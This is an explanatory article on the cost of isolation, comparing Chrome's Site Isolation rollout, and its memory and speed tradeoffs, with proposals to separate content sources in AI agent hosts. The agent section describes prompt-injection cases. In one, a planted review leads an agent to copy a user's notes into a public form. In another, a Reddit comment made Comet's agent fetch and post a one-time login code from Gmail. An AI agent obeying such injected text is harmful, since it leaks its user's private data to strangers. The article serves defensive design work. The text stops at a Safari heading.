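# The cost of isolation in browsers and in AI agent hosts

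## What is separated in a browser and in an agent host

In computer security, isolation means keeping the programs and data of different parties apart so that a fault or attack in one part of a system does not spread to the rest. Web browsers isolate websites from one another because a single browser runs code from many companies, most of them unknown to the user. In 2018 Google made this isolation much stricter in desktop Chrome, even though the browser would need about a tenth more memory. Developers of agent hosts, the programs that run AI agents, now face a similar decision. These programs usually give emails, web pages and tool results to the same language model, and text from one source can change what the agent does with another. Keeping the sources apart would limit the damage, but it would also cost money, take time and make the agent less useful. Developers disagree about whether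 the tradeoff is worthwhile.

A user might ask an agent to compare laptops on three online shops and save the result in a notes service where she is signed in and also keeps her bank details. Each shop's page carries customer reviews and advertisements beside the shop's own text. Such outside material is normal on the web. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 per site among the top thousand sites.

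### Origins, sites and processes

A browser tells websites apart by their addresses. An origin is the combination of an address's scheme, host name and port, so `https://www.shop.example` and `https://login.shop.example` are two origins, and changing `https` to `http` in either makes another. A site is a coarser unit, the scheme and the registered domain, so both `https` addresses belong to the same site. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that many unrelated people hold names under some domains, such as github.io, so browsers use a public list of these domains to treat each name as its own site.

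The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin reading data that belongs to another. If a shop is open in one tab and the user's notes are in another, a script on the shop's page cannot read the notes. This holds even if the shop's page loads the notes service in a frame (a page embedded in another page). The rule has exceptions, such as letting a page show images or run scripts from other origins. It also varies so much between browser functions that W3C's *Same Origin Policy* opens by stating that there is no single same-origin policy. Users can still move data between origins themselves, for example by copying a price from a shop into their notes. They do this knowingly, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, do not count it as a violation.

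A browser runs a page's code in a renderer process, an operating-system process with few rights, while a more privileged browser process manages things like cookies and saved passwords. The operating system stops each process from reading another's memory, but there is no such barrier within a single process. If the shop's page and a frame from the notes service share a renderer process, their data sits in the same memory, and only the browser's own code keeps the shop's script from reading the notes, by comparing origins before it hands over any data.

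Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe two ways past that code. The first is to exploit a bug in the renderer. A page also titled *Site Isolation*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five successive releases. The second is a transient execution attack, such as Spectre, which needs no bug in the browser and reads memory through traces left by instructions that the processor ran speculatively and then discarded. A hostile page could bring the victim's site into its own process by loading it in a frame or a pop-up.

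Under Site Isolation, each Chrome renderer process holds documents from only one site, so the operating system's process isolation separates sites from each other. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes how the browser process also checks each renderer's requests, so that a renderer controlled by an attacker cannot get another site's cookies just by requesting them. Chrome isolates sites rather than origins because some pages depend on access to pages from other origins under the same registered domain.

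### What an agent host does

An agent host is the program that runs an AI agent, gives it tools and decides what its model sees. The model only turns text and images into more text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps for a request to put a weather forecast into a spreadsheet, and the laptop errand would run the same way. The host gathers the user's message, its own standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes about the user, and sends all of it to the model. The model replies with the name of a tool and what to do with it, such as opening the first shop's page. The host opens the page, adds its text to the earlier material and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the host reaches its step limit.

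The context is all the text and images a model receives when it produces its next output. By the time the agent writes to the notes service, its context holds the user's request, three shop pages with their reviews and advertisements, and whatever the notes service displayed when the agent opened it. Nothing in the basic loop removes the first shop's text. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in a shared context.

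Agent hosts have some separation between tool servers. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, the host keeps a separate connection to each server, and the protocol's design principles forbid servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. However, the host keeps the full history and also handles "context aggregation", so the model receives the outputs of different servers together.

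### How text on one page misdirects an action on another

Suppose a review on the second shop's page contains an instruction to copy the user's existing notes into the shop's public question form before saving anything. The review is plain text, so the filters that sites use against malicious code let it through, and in an ordinary browser it is harmless. But the agent's model receives it in the same stream as the user's request and may act on it. This is called prompt injection, in which text in the content an agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user.

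If the model does follow the review, the host opens the notes and submits the form with the user's own sign-in. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because it restricts scripts that reach from one origin into another, whereas the agent has read one page and typed into a second, much as a person would. Browsers let people do this, and now they also let a program do it that strangers can steer. Wang and colleagues describe the injected text as acting, in effect, as a "script" for the agent.

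Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, carried out an attack of this kind on Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user pressed a button to summarise the page, the agent looked up her email address in her Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her open Gmail account and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or attached agents early in 2026. They stole data across origins on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for such a theft in three other browsers. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection.

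Wang and colleagues also found leaks in benign use, without an attacker. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on that page, the agent may include what it saw in a frame that belongs to someone else.

### Three things a host could divide

Here, a source is the party that a piece of content comes from, such as a website, an email sender or a tool provider. Separation by source means keeping content from different sources in different contexts, model calls or memory stores. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often share one structural cause, the loss of this kind of boundary. Browsers are a rough guide to where the boundaries might go.

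| In an agent host | Nearest browser counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Site | One web page can mix text from several sources |
| Agent host | Browser process | The host acts on requests that a persuadable model composed |
| Context | Memory of a renderer process | No origin check operates inside a context |
| Model call | A running renderer process | The call's output can carry injected text onward |
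| Stored memory | Cookies and site storage | One saved note can blend several sources |

Dividing the context would mean showing the model one shop at a time. Two sites that share a renderer process still have the browser's checks between them, but a shared context has no such checks. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the transformer, the architecture behind these models, lets every token (a word or a piece of one) attend to every other token in the context. The hostile review can therefore influence every later choice the model makes. In this respect, a shared context is weaker than the shared process that Chrome gave up. But an agent also has a greater need to share. A shop's page ordinarily has no reason to read the user's notes, whereas a model has to see three prices together to compare them. Google makes the same point about agents in Chrome, which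 by their nature have to operate across websites.

A model call is one run of the model over one context. A host can divide calls by what they may do as well as by what they read. The call that reads the second shop's page could have no tools, and a later call, which never sees that page, could write the note. The first call would then be a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools and cannot act. It resembles a renderer process, which also has few rights, but a renderer sends structured messages that the browser process can check, while a model's output may be free text. If the host pastes that text into the next context, the text may include the reviewer's instruction, and the separation then gives little protection. It is much safer to pass on a price and the product's model number than a paragraph.

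Stored memory outlasts the session. Many agents write notes to files, which the host loads into later contexts. After the errand, the agent might record that the user wants a 14-inch screen and that the second shop was cheapest. Browsers can file cookies and other stored data under the site they belong to, but the agent's note combines information from the user and three shops, so it has no single owner. Hosts also shorten a long context by having the model summarise it, and Pirch and colleagues warn that maliciously injected data may persist through this step and influence the agent later. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), current benchmarks typically reset the context between tasks, which hides any leak from one session to the next.

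Each of these divisions requires the host to know where a piece of text came from, and a web address only partly shows this. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard attribution credits 58.7% of third-party elements to the page's own site, because a third party's script wrote them into the page. Reviews are harder to attribute, since if the shop's own server delivers them, even Iqbal's finer method would count the hostile review as the shop's. A host that separated content by website could then keep the review away from the user's notes but not from the shop's checkout button.

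### Five kinds of cost

Separation has five drawbacks. It uses computing resources, which include memory, processor time and model use. In Chrome it mostly used more memory, and in an agent it is likely to require extra model calls. It also adds delay before a page appears or a task ends. It can make web pages stop working properly and keep agents from finishing tasks. For agents, researchers usually measure this loss of usefulness by the task completion rate, the share of legitimate test tasks that an agent finishes, and compare it with the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Separation also takes up users' attention through approvals, which are requests that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. Finally, engineers have to build and maintain the barriers, which can be a lot of work. Chrome's version came to almost 450,000 lines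 of code.

Developers can often trade one of these for another. A host that cannot determine whether the second shop's form is part of the errand might refuse to fill it in, ask the user, or make another model call to check. Iqbal's prototype, which shows the model one page element at a time, disrupts 3.7% of tasks, takes longer, and asks for consent before it acts on third-party content. Asking the user may help less than it appears to, since Pirch and colleagues expect approval fatigue and expect that users will tend to grant more access than they should.

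Researchers and developers have drawn three conclusions from this. The first is that the host should separate the sources, so that text from the second shop never reaches the step that opens the notes. The second is that the model should keep everything in one context, where it can compare freely, and that the host should defend it by other means, such as training against injection, checks on proposed actions and approvals. The third is that the host should control data flows instead of separating websites. For example, it could use information-flow labels, which are tags that stay with the data as the agent uses it and record whether the data is trusted and who may receive it.

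## What Site Isolation cost Chrome and why Google accepted it

Google's engineers began work on Site Isolation because of ordinary bugs in the renderer, although people often describe it as Google's answer to Spectre. The work took about five years. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, gave the engineers a reason to hurry and made the cost easier to justify. By July of that year, Chrome was giving each site its own process for nearly all its desktop users.

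### From research browsers to Chrome

Chrome launched in 2008 with a design that protected the user's computer from websites but did little to protect websites from each other. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how Chrome ran pages in restricted processes so that a malicious page could not install software, record keystrokes in other programs or read files from the disk. They reviewed a year of disclosed vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and found that the design would have contained 38 of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code. However, they listed isolation between origins as out of scope. An attacker who took control of a renderer could still collect every site's cookies and all the passwords saved in the browser.

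They left this gap to preserve compatibility. Several research groups had proposed browsers that kept sites, or even single pages, apart, but these broke some existing pages, and Barth and colleagues argued that a browser's usefulness depends on the sites it can show. Reis knew the alternative well. In *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* (2019), he dates his first multi-process prototype to 2007, when he was a doctoral student.

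Reis and colleagues later measured the compatibility problem. Research browsers such as Gazelle, OP2 and IBOS gave each origin its own process. But on up to 13.4% of page loads, a page changed its origin while running so that it could work with another subdomain. Chrome therefore chose to isolate sites instead of origins.

For its first ten years, Chrome separated sites only where this was fairly easy. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* explains that typing a new address could move a tab to a new process, but following a link usually did not, and a frame usually ran in the same process as the page containing it. If too many processes were open, Chrome reused old ones for new pages, even when this put different sites in the same process.

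Frames were the hardest part, because rendering engines dated from before browsers had several processes and were built to handle a whole page in one process. Reis's team formed in 2013, when Google split its rendering engine, Blink, off from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. The team wanted to limit what an attacker could steal by exploiting a renderer bug. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read documents from other origins.

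### One site per process

Under the new design, the browser process works out the site from the address each time a tab or frame opens a page, and chooses a renderer process that holds only that site. Suppose the laptop shop's page loads the user's notes service in a frame. The shop's process holds the shop's document and, in place of the notes, an empty stand-in that Reis and colleagues call a proxy. The notes service's process holds the notes and a proxy for the shop.

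Pages from different sites can still send each other messages. When the shop's script messages the frame, the shop's process finds the proxy and sends the message to the browser process, which forwards it to the notes service's process. Each renderer draws only its own frames, and a separate process combines them on the screen, so the shop cannot read the notes from the combined image.

Many browser features relied on all of a page's frames being in one process. The "find in page" command used to search them one after another. Now the browser process has to collect matches from several renderers without letting one site learn whether the word appears in another site's frame, and it has to cope if a renderer crashes. Slides by Reis and colleagues list about thirty features that the team updated, including printing, spellchecking, drag and drop and the password manager.

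Even when different sites' documents run in separate processes, a page can still bring another site's data into its own process, because any page may request images and scripts from anywhere. A hostile page could request the user's notes from another site as if they were an image. No image would appear, but the text of the notes would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore has a filter, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, which stops HTML, XML and JSON files, which often carry private data, before they reach another site's renderer.

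Many web servers label scripts as HTML, so the filter cannot rely on the declared type alone. In most cases it also checks the beginning of the file, and it blocks the file only if the content matches the label. Reis and colleagues found that the filter blocks less than 1% of responses this way, compared with 20% if it used only the label. The engineers accepted some leaks to avoid breaking pages, so the filter lets a file through when the check is inconclusive.

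The project took about 4,000 commits (sets of code changes) from around 350 contributors over the five years. Twenty people made 72% of the commits. In all, the contributors added or changed about 450,000 lines across 9,000 files, in a browser that Reis puts at more than five million lines of C++. This was a large but mostly one-time effort for Google, whereas Chrome would keep using the extra memory on users' computers for as long as they ran it.

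Websites had to change very little. In the months around the launch, the team received about 20 reports of implementation bugs and fixed most of them. One visible difference remained, which was that if a page resized a frame and immediately sent it a message, the frame might process the message before receiving its new size. Few sites depended on the old order, so the team kept the new behaviour and published advice for their developers.

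### What Spectre changed

In June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher in Google's Project Zero security team, discovered the flaw behind Spectre and Meltdown. Companies across the industry then spent six months preparing fixes in secret. The attack exploits the way processors save time. A value from main memory may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, and while waiting for it, the processor predicts what the program will do next and starts that work. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some side effects remain, including data left in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used values.

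Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, illustrate this with two lines of code. The code checks whether a number x is a valid position in a list. If it is, the code reads the value there and uses it to choose an entry to read from a second list. An attack on this code goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of x, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
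2. She makes sure that the length of the first list is not in the cache, and supplies an x that points well outside the list, to a secret elsewhere in memory.
3. While the processor waits for the length, it assumes that the check will succeed. It reads the secret and then loads the corresponding entry of the second list into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its work, but the entry stays in the cache.
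5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of the second list. One is faster than the others, and its position reveals the secret value.

She can repeat this with other values of x to read the rest of the memory byte by byte. On the web, she can write such code herself and put it on a page instead of having to find it in someone else's program. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the browser process running it.

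Meltdown is a related attack that lets a program read the memory of the operating system's kernel. It mattered less to browser design because operating systems could block it by moving the kernel's memory out of the program's address space. They could not do the same for Spectre attacks within one process, because only the browser has a record of which parts of the process's memory belong to a shop and which to a notes service.

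Spectre also changed what Google had to assume about attackers. Before Spectre, the browser's checks inside the renderer had seemed adequate as long as they had no bugs. Engineers could not fix Spectre as they would a renderer bug, because processor makers are unlikely to give up speculation, which makes programs much faster. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) therefore told developers to assume that any active content, such as JavaScript, can read everything in its process.

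### Why the cheaper fixes failed

Browser makers first tried to prevent attackers from measuring time precisely. The attack seems to require precise timing because reading a value from the cache is only slightly faster than reading it from main memory. Most major browsers made their timers coarser, with steps of between 20 microseconds and a millisecond, and added random variation. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets two threads access the same memory, because one thread can count continuously while the other uses the count as a clock.

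Attackers could get around the timer restrictions in several ways. The Chromium project noted that the web offers so many direct and indirect clocks that it is difficult even to list them. An attacker with only a coarse clock can also amplify the signal, for example by repeating the leaking step until small timing differences add up to a large one. Cache timing is also only one of the ways to recover what a processor did speculatively. The restrictions also hurt honest developers, such as those of AutoCAD's web application, which depended on SharedArrayBuffer.

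Later research has given Google little reason to reconsider. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), which studies leaks that an attacker measures with remote timers, lists a series of JavaScript and WebAssembly attacks since then. One stole access tokens from web applications in Firefox, and another worked on a more recent version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

The other low-overhead approach was to change the machine code that V8 generates from JavaScript. V8's engineers could add arithmetic that forces an out-of-range position back into the list even when the processor has predicted wrongly. With that change, the processor in the example above would never read the secret. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* reports that such changes barely slowed Speedometer, a benchmark that resembles ordinary web applications, but slowed heavy computation by up to 15%.

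This fix was incomplete, though a complete one might have been worth a 15% slowdown on a few workloads. It works against attacks that exploit a mispredicted bounds check, but not against Spectre-STL, also called Variant 4. In that attack, the processor wrongly predicts that a read does not depend on an earlier write still in progress, and so uses the old value. Compilers have no practical way to prevent this everywhere. Chromium's engineers also doubted that they could find all the vulnerable code in a program as large as a renderer, and thought that compiler changes would mainly "buy some time" for Site Isolation.

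In a May 2018 email quoted in the same document, Daniel Clifford reported that people working on V8 were "increasingly convinced that there is no viable alternative to Site Isolation". Reis and colleagues reached the same view when they compared the three approaches against a published catalogue of attacks. For data inside the attacker's process, coarser timers were at best a partial defence and compiler changes missed some attacks entirely, while Site Isolation mitigated every applicable attack. Site Isolation assumes that the attacker can read the whole process, so it tries to keep anything worth stealing out of that process rather than stop the leak.

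### How much of the decision was due to Spectre

Google began deploying the design before Spectre was widely known. Chrome 56, in early 2017, used separate processes to keep web frames away from browser extensions, which have more privileges than ordinary pages. This affected only about 1% of page loads, so mistakes would do limited harm. Chrome 63, at the end of the year, let company administrators isolate particular sites or all of them, and those early users reported at least 24 problems. Google then enabled Site Isolation for all sites in desktop Chrome 67, which the team dates to May 2018. Google's July announcement, *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), states that 99% of desktop users had it and that Google was withholding it from the other 1% to monitor performance.

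The announcement also states that the team had pursued the change for several years "independently of Spectre". The release record supports Google's claim. Reis's slides add that Site Isolation was already removing other sites' data from the process "for a different reason", and they summarize Spectre's effect as "Hurry up and get it ready".

The order in which Google finished the work supports the same conclusion. Spectre only lets an attacker read memory, but an attacker who takes over the renderer through a bug can also make it send false requests, such as claiming to be the notes service to get its cookies. To stop this, the browser process has to check each request against the site that the renderer holds. These checks were the project's original aim, but Google shipped the protection against Spectre as soon as it was ready, with many of the checks still missing. Chromium's design document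 dates full protection on desktop to around Chrome 77, more than a year later.

It is harder to say whether Google would have accepted the extra memory use without Spectre. Reis and colleagues justify it by the severity of transient execution attacks and the drawbacks of the other fixes, and both reasons come from Spectre. But the team had spent about four years on the project before Horn's discovery and would presumably have wanted to release something. Chromium's engineers had also considered a version that would use less memory by isolating only the sites that users are likely to log into. They decided against it on desktop because of the performance they had measured, the simplicity of one rule for all sites and the extra protection. Without Spectre, Site Isolation would probably have arrived later, and perhaps for fewer sites.

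### How Chrome kept the cost down

A page with four frames from four other sites needs five renderer processes under Site Isolation, where Chrome previously used one. If Chrome had created a new process every time one was needed, memory use would have risen by much more than a tenth.

Chrome saves the most by sharing processes within a site. When a page contains a frame from an advertising company, for example, Chrome looks for a process that already holds that company's site in any tab and puts the frame there. Ten open tabs may then need only one process for an advertiser that appears in all of them. A frame that crashes or runs slowly can affect the others in its process, but frames are usually small enough for the risk to be worth taking. Chrome is more careful with whole tabs, and lets two from the same site share a process only after the total number of processes passes a limit that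 depends on the computer. The limit cannot be a strict maximum, because a user can always open another site.

Chrome also limits overhead by isolating sites rather than origins and by keeping images from other sites in the process of the page that shows them. At first, it also let browser extensions share processes with each other.

Starting a process also takes time. Chrome hides some of this delay by starting the process while it waits for the page to arrive over the network. That does not help if the page is already stored on the computer, as it often is when the user presses the back button. For these cases Chrome keeps a spare renderer process ready, gives it to the next site that needs one, and then prepares another in the background. The spare uses memory, so Chrome doesn't keep one on computers with little memory or once the number of processes has passed the limit.

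### The comparison of October 2018

Reis and colleagues measured the effects of Site Isolation on real users over two weeks from 1 October 2018. They compared two equal-sized groups of people using Chrome 69 on Windows desktops and laptops, one with Site Isolation and one without. The data came from Chrome's usage reporting, which is on unless users turn it off. The two groups loaded similar numbers of pages, and the number of open tabs differed by at most 1.5%, so a difference in memory use is unlikely to reflect a difference in browsing.

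The following figures cover all of the browser's processes combined. The lower percentiles correspond to light use and the 99th to very heavy use.

| Percentile | Memory without Site Isolation | Memory with Site Isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 353 MB | 398 MB | 12.6% |
| 50th | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12.3% |
| 75th | 1,118 MB | 1,241 MB | 11.0% |
| 95th | 2,857 MB | 3,131 MB | 9.6% |
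| 99th | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |

"About a tenth" is a fair summary of the extra memory Site Isolation used. The percentage fell as use got heavier, but the amount rose from 45 MB to almost 500 MB for the heaviest users.

The number of renderer processes grew much faster than memory use. It rose by 43.5% at the median, from 4.4 to 6.2, and by 50.6% at the 99th percentile, from 35.0 to 52.7. Memory grew more slowly mainly because most of a renderer's memory holds page contents, which take up roughly the same space however Chrome divides them. With Site Isolation, the median renderer used 42.3 MB of private memory, down from 87.2 MB. Renderers also ran for less time, especially at the 99th percentile, where their lifetime fell by 55.5%. Each extra process adds the fixed overhead of running it. Dividing the extra memory at the 99th percentile by the extra processes gives about 28 MB each,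 but this estimate is rough because the users with the most processes may not be the ones using the most memory.

Sharing limited the number of processes. At the 99th percentile, users had 41.9 different sites open, so Chrome needed at least that many processes. Without sharing, it might have needed up to 79.7. It used 52.7, much closer to the minimum. Memory use probably rose by a smaller percentage for heavy users because they have more opportunities for sharing and often have no spare process.

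Pages appeared almost as quickly as before. The share of page changes that required switching processes rose from 5.73% to 56.0%, but the time until the first text or image appeared increased by at most 2.25% (from 457 to 467 milliseconds at the 25th percentile). Without the spare process, the increase would have been 5.1%. Frames in separate processes can also load in parallel, which offsets some of the delay.

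Site Isolation slowed back and forward navigations more. At the 25th percentile, the delay rose by 28.3%, from 177 to 227 milliseconds. Without the spare process, the increase was 40.7%. The percentage is large only because these pages loaded quickly to begin with, and at the 99th percentile the increase was 6.8%.

Chrome responded to mouse scrolling 1.3% more slowly at the median and 8.6% more slowly at the 99th percentile, because it sometimes had to query a renderer to find which frame was under the pointer. The browser process's average processor use rose by 8.2% at the 99th percentile, because it had more coordinating to do, while each renderer's fell by 33.5%, because more renderers shared the work. All these figures come from Google's engineers and cover only Windows, so they are weak evidence about smaller devices. On Android, Google judged that full isolation used too much memory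 and isolated fewer sites.

### Why the single-page tests looked worse

Reis and colleagues also ran a more conventional benchmark. They loaded each of eleven popular web addresses in a single tab of an otherwise empty browser, with and without Site Isolation. They replayed recorded network traffic to keep the runs consistent and took the median of five trials.

In these tests, memory use rose most for wowprogress.com, a gaming site whose page needed ten processes and used 89% more memory. The pages for amazon.com and seatguru.com both needed five processes, but memory use rose by 5% for amazon.com and 31% for seatguru.com. Amazon's page used more memory to begin with, so the same overhead was a smaller part of the total. Even Google's home page, which had no frames from other sites, used 4% more memory because of the spare process.

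These measurements are accurate, but most users seldom browse under the conditions tested. The benchmark opened only one tab, so it excluded Chrome's most important way to reduce overhead, which is sharing processes between tabs. The median user had four tabs open, and pages with as many frames as wowprogress.com may make up only a small part of anyone's browsing. If Google had relied on the benchmark, it might well have concluded that Site Isolation's overhead was too high.

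The benchmark was also wrong about speed, but this time it was too optimistic. Most pages appeared sooner with Site Isolation than without it, because replayed traffic arrives quickly and the spare process was always ready. On real networks, users saw a slight slowdown. Scaling down all the benchmark's results would therefore not have corrected them. Single-page tests were still useful for showing how overhead varies with a page's structure, and other researchers can repeat them. But to learn how much Site Isolation would affect users, Google had to try it on them, which required building most of it first.

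### What Chrome regained and what stayed exposed

Chrome offset some of this overhead by undoing weaker Spectre fixes, which it no longer depended on once other sites' data was out of the process. On desktop, it restored precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer and removed the compiler fixes, which V8 now leaves off by default wherever Chromium uses Site Isolation. Scripts that do heavy computation could therefore run up to 15% faster than with those compiler fixes, a gain that doesn't appear in a comparison of memory use.

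SharedArrayBuffer later returned with conditions. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2021) describes a plan to offer it only to websites that opt into stricter isolation, which lets data from other origins enter their process only if those origins agree.

Site Isolation also made renderer bugs less valuable to attackers. In the six months after the launch, Chrome received 2 reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, compared with 9 in the six months before, and Site Isolation mitigated both. These numbers are small, and researchers may have turned their attention elsewhere, as the team expected. Other defences now build on Site Isolation. According to Chromium's current guidance on compromised renderers, most of the protections it lists depend on the attacker's page and the victim's page being in separate processes.

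Site Isolation left much exposed. Images, video, audio, scripts and stylesheets from other sites could still enter an attacker's process, and so could private files that the filter failed to recognise. Two subdomains of one site could still share a process. Site Isolation does not stop attacks that read memory across processes, so browsers depend on processor and operating system fixes for those. Chrome also continued to handle graphics for all sites in one process, because its engineers did not think splitting it was practical. The new barriers also had bugs. A researcher earned $8,000 for showing that a compromised renderer could misreport where a piece of content came from and so run its own code as another site.

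Some of the process sharing that reduced Site Isolation's overhead also weakened its security. *Spook.js*, by Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, demonstrated a Spectre attack on Chrome with Site Isolation fully enabled, though the attack requires considerable expertise. According to The Hacker News (2021), Google responded by running browser extensions in separate processes, starting with Chrome 92. This ended the sharing that had helped to keep the number of processes down. The researchers also advised websites to keep user-supplied code apart from their other content, since Chrome would not necessarily separate the two.

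## How phones, Firefox and Safari handled the same cost

Spectre affected every browser that ran scripts from several sites in one process. Google had nearly finished replacing this design in desktop Chrome, but phones had less memory. Mozilla had to do similar work in Firefox, where each new process used a lot of memory before it displayed anything. Apple relied on lighter defences in Safari for years. All three companies faced the same attack, so their different responses help show why developers adopt isolation or put it off.

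### Chrome on Android isolates only some sites

Engadget's *Chrome for Android update protects against Spectre-like chip hacks* (October 2019) reported that Chrome 77 was bringing Site Isolation to Android, but only for sites where users enter passwords. When a user types a password on a site, Chrome adds the site to a list stored on the phone and keeps it in its own process. Other sites can still share processes.

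In the earlier example, the notes service would get its own process once the user signed in with a password. The three laptop shops might share a process if she had no accounts with them. A hostile page in the shared process could perhaps learn which laptops she had looked at, but it could not read her notes. Because a new user has not entered any passwords yet, Google also supplied a crowdsourced list of the sites where mobile users most often enter them.

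Google reported on the Chromium Blog that the rule added about 3–5% to total memory use in practice, compared with about 10% for isolating every site on desktop. Chrome applied the rule only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory. As on desktop, Google left it off for 1% of users to monitor performance.

The password rule missed some sites where people log in, because someone who presses a "Sign in with Google" button may never type a password on the site itself. In Chrome 92, Google (2021) extended isolation to sites that use OAuth, the usual protocol for such logins. Chrome also began isolating sites that send a Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy header, which asks the browser to separate a page from pages on other sites that might open or control its window. Google took the header as a sign that a site may hold sensitive data, so developers could request isolation for their own sites by sending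 it. To keep the list short, Chrome adds these sites only after the user has interacted with them, and it favours recently used ones. With these limits, Google found no noticeable effect on Chrome's overall memory use or speed.

At the same time, Google turned off V8's Spectre fixes on Android, as it had on desktop. Site Isolation did not cover every site on Android, so sites outside the list presumably had less protection than before. Google advised developers concerned about Spectre to send the header.

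Google judged in 2021 that isolating every site was still "too costly for most Android devices", though users could turn it on. In August 2026, Chromium's status page still gave the 2 GB threshold and listed no support for WebView, the component that other Android apps use to show web pages. Phones have gained a lot of memory since 2019, so memory alone may not explain why the threshold and the selective approach have lasted. Perhaps Google sees little benefit in isolating the remaining sites now that Chrome protects those where people log in.

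### Firefox had to shrink its processes first

By mid-2018, Mozilla was working on Project Fission, its version of Site Isolation. At the time, Firefox ran websites in four content processes, its name for renderer processes. Maglione (2018) estimated in *Fission MemShrink Newsletter #1* that an average session with site isolation would need at least 100.

Each Firefox content process had a memory overhead of 17 to 21 MB on Windows 10 and 25 to 35 MB on Linux and macOS, whatever page it showed, so 100 processes would need between 2 and 3.5 GB. Maglione wanted to keep that total below 1 GB. The engineers therefore had to reduce the overhead to less than 10 MB per process, a cut of at least 7 MB even on Windows.

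Part of the overhead came from Firefox's design. Andrew McCreight, another engineer on the project, said in the same discussion that content processes load some of the browser's own JavaScript. He believed that other browsers did not write their interfaces in JavaScript. Processes also cannot easily share the machine code a JavaScript engine generates as it runs, so each one needs its own copy.

Few large savings were available, so Maglione asked colleagues to eliminate every avoidable use of 50 KB or more of memory and at least half of the 5 KB ones. Engineers delayed loading scripts until a process needed them, moved interface text into memory that all the processes could share, and deleted old code. They saved 3–4 MB per process in about a month.

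Some savings were smaller than they first appeared. Maglione expected to save only about 200 KB from the threads that each process set aside for playing media. Each process had at least eight of these threads, with 256 KB reserved for each, or 2 MB for eight, but he pointed out that Windows supplies most of this memory only when a thread uses it. If the team missed its overall memory target, Firefox could unload background tabs more aggressively, but it would then respond more slowly.

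The estimate of 100 processes was probably too high for most people. Mozilla's engineers had based it partly on the number of origins that typical pages on popular sites load. One engineer also reported that ten randomly chosen tabs in Chrome produced about 80 renderer processes. But in Google's comparison of Chrome users in October 2018, even very heavy users had about 53 processes. The browsers share processes differently, and Maglione called his figure conservative. Still, the gap suggests that Mozilla's counts had the same weakness as Google's single-page tests.

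Mozilla used its early memory savings to double the number of content processes from four to eight in Firefox 66, according to *Doubling the Number of Content Processes in Firefox*. Different sites could still share a process. In September 2020, a Mozilla engineer wrote on paul.bone.id.au that he was joining a new effort to reduce memory use so that Mozilla could enable Fission. He expected it would be hard for Firefox to keep its reputation for using less memory than Chrome.

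Memory was only part of the work, and gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reported that almost every Firefox engineering team would have to contribute. Mozilla aimed to reach the first milestone in February 2019 but had no release date. It brought the design to desktop Firefox in 2021, and Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) cited Meltdown and Spectre as the reason for separating sites' memory. Mozilla does not seem to have published a comparison of memory use among real users, as Google did, so it is unclear whether the released version met the 10 MB target or how much memory it added.

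The work took longer on Android. Mozilla's main bug report for it, *Make GeckoView Fission Compatible*, dates from about 2020, and developers closed it as fixed in early 2026. In *Determine and implement site isolation policy for Android Fission*, the developer cpeterson asked whether Firefox should make the same tradeoff as Chrome, and later recorded a decision to isolate only "high-value" sites.

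In January 2026, Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026) announced protection against Spectre using "the same Site Isolation safeguards" as desktop Firefox. But according to a later forum post from Mozilla (2026), version 147 had moved to the new architecture with website isolation still turned off in the ordinary release. Nightly, the test version, isolated some sites, and users of the ordinary release could opt in to isolating high-value sites through a menu of experiments. In September a Mozilla employee confirmed that the goal was to make isolation the default. Mozilla was still asking testers about crashes, memory, battery use and missing browsing history, and one had complained that Firefox was slower and used more battery.

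### Safari relied on defences inside the process

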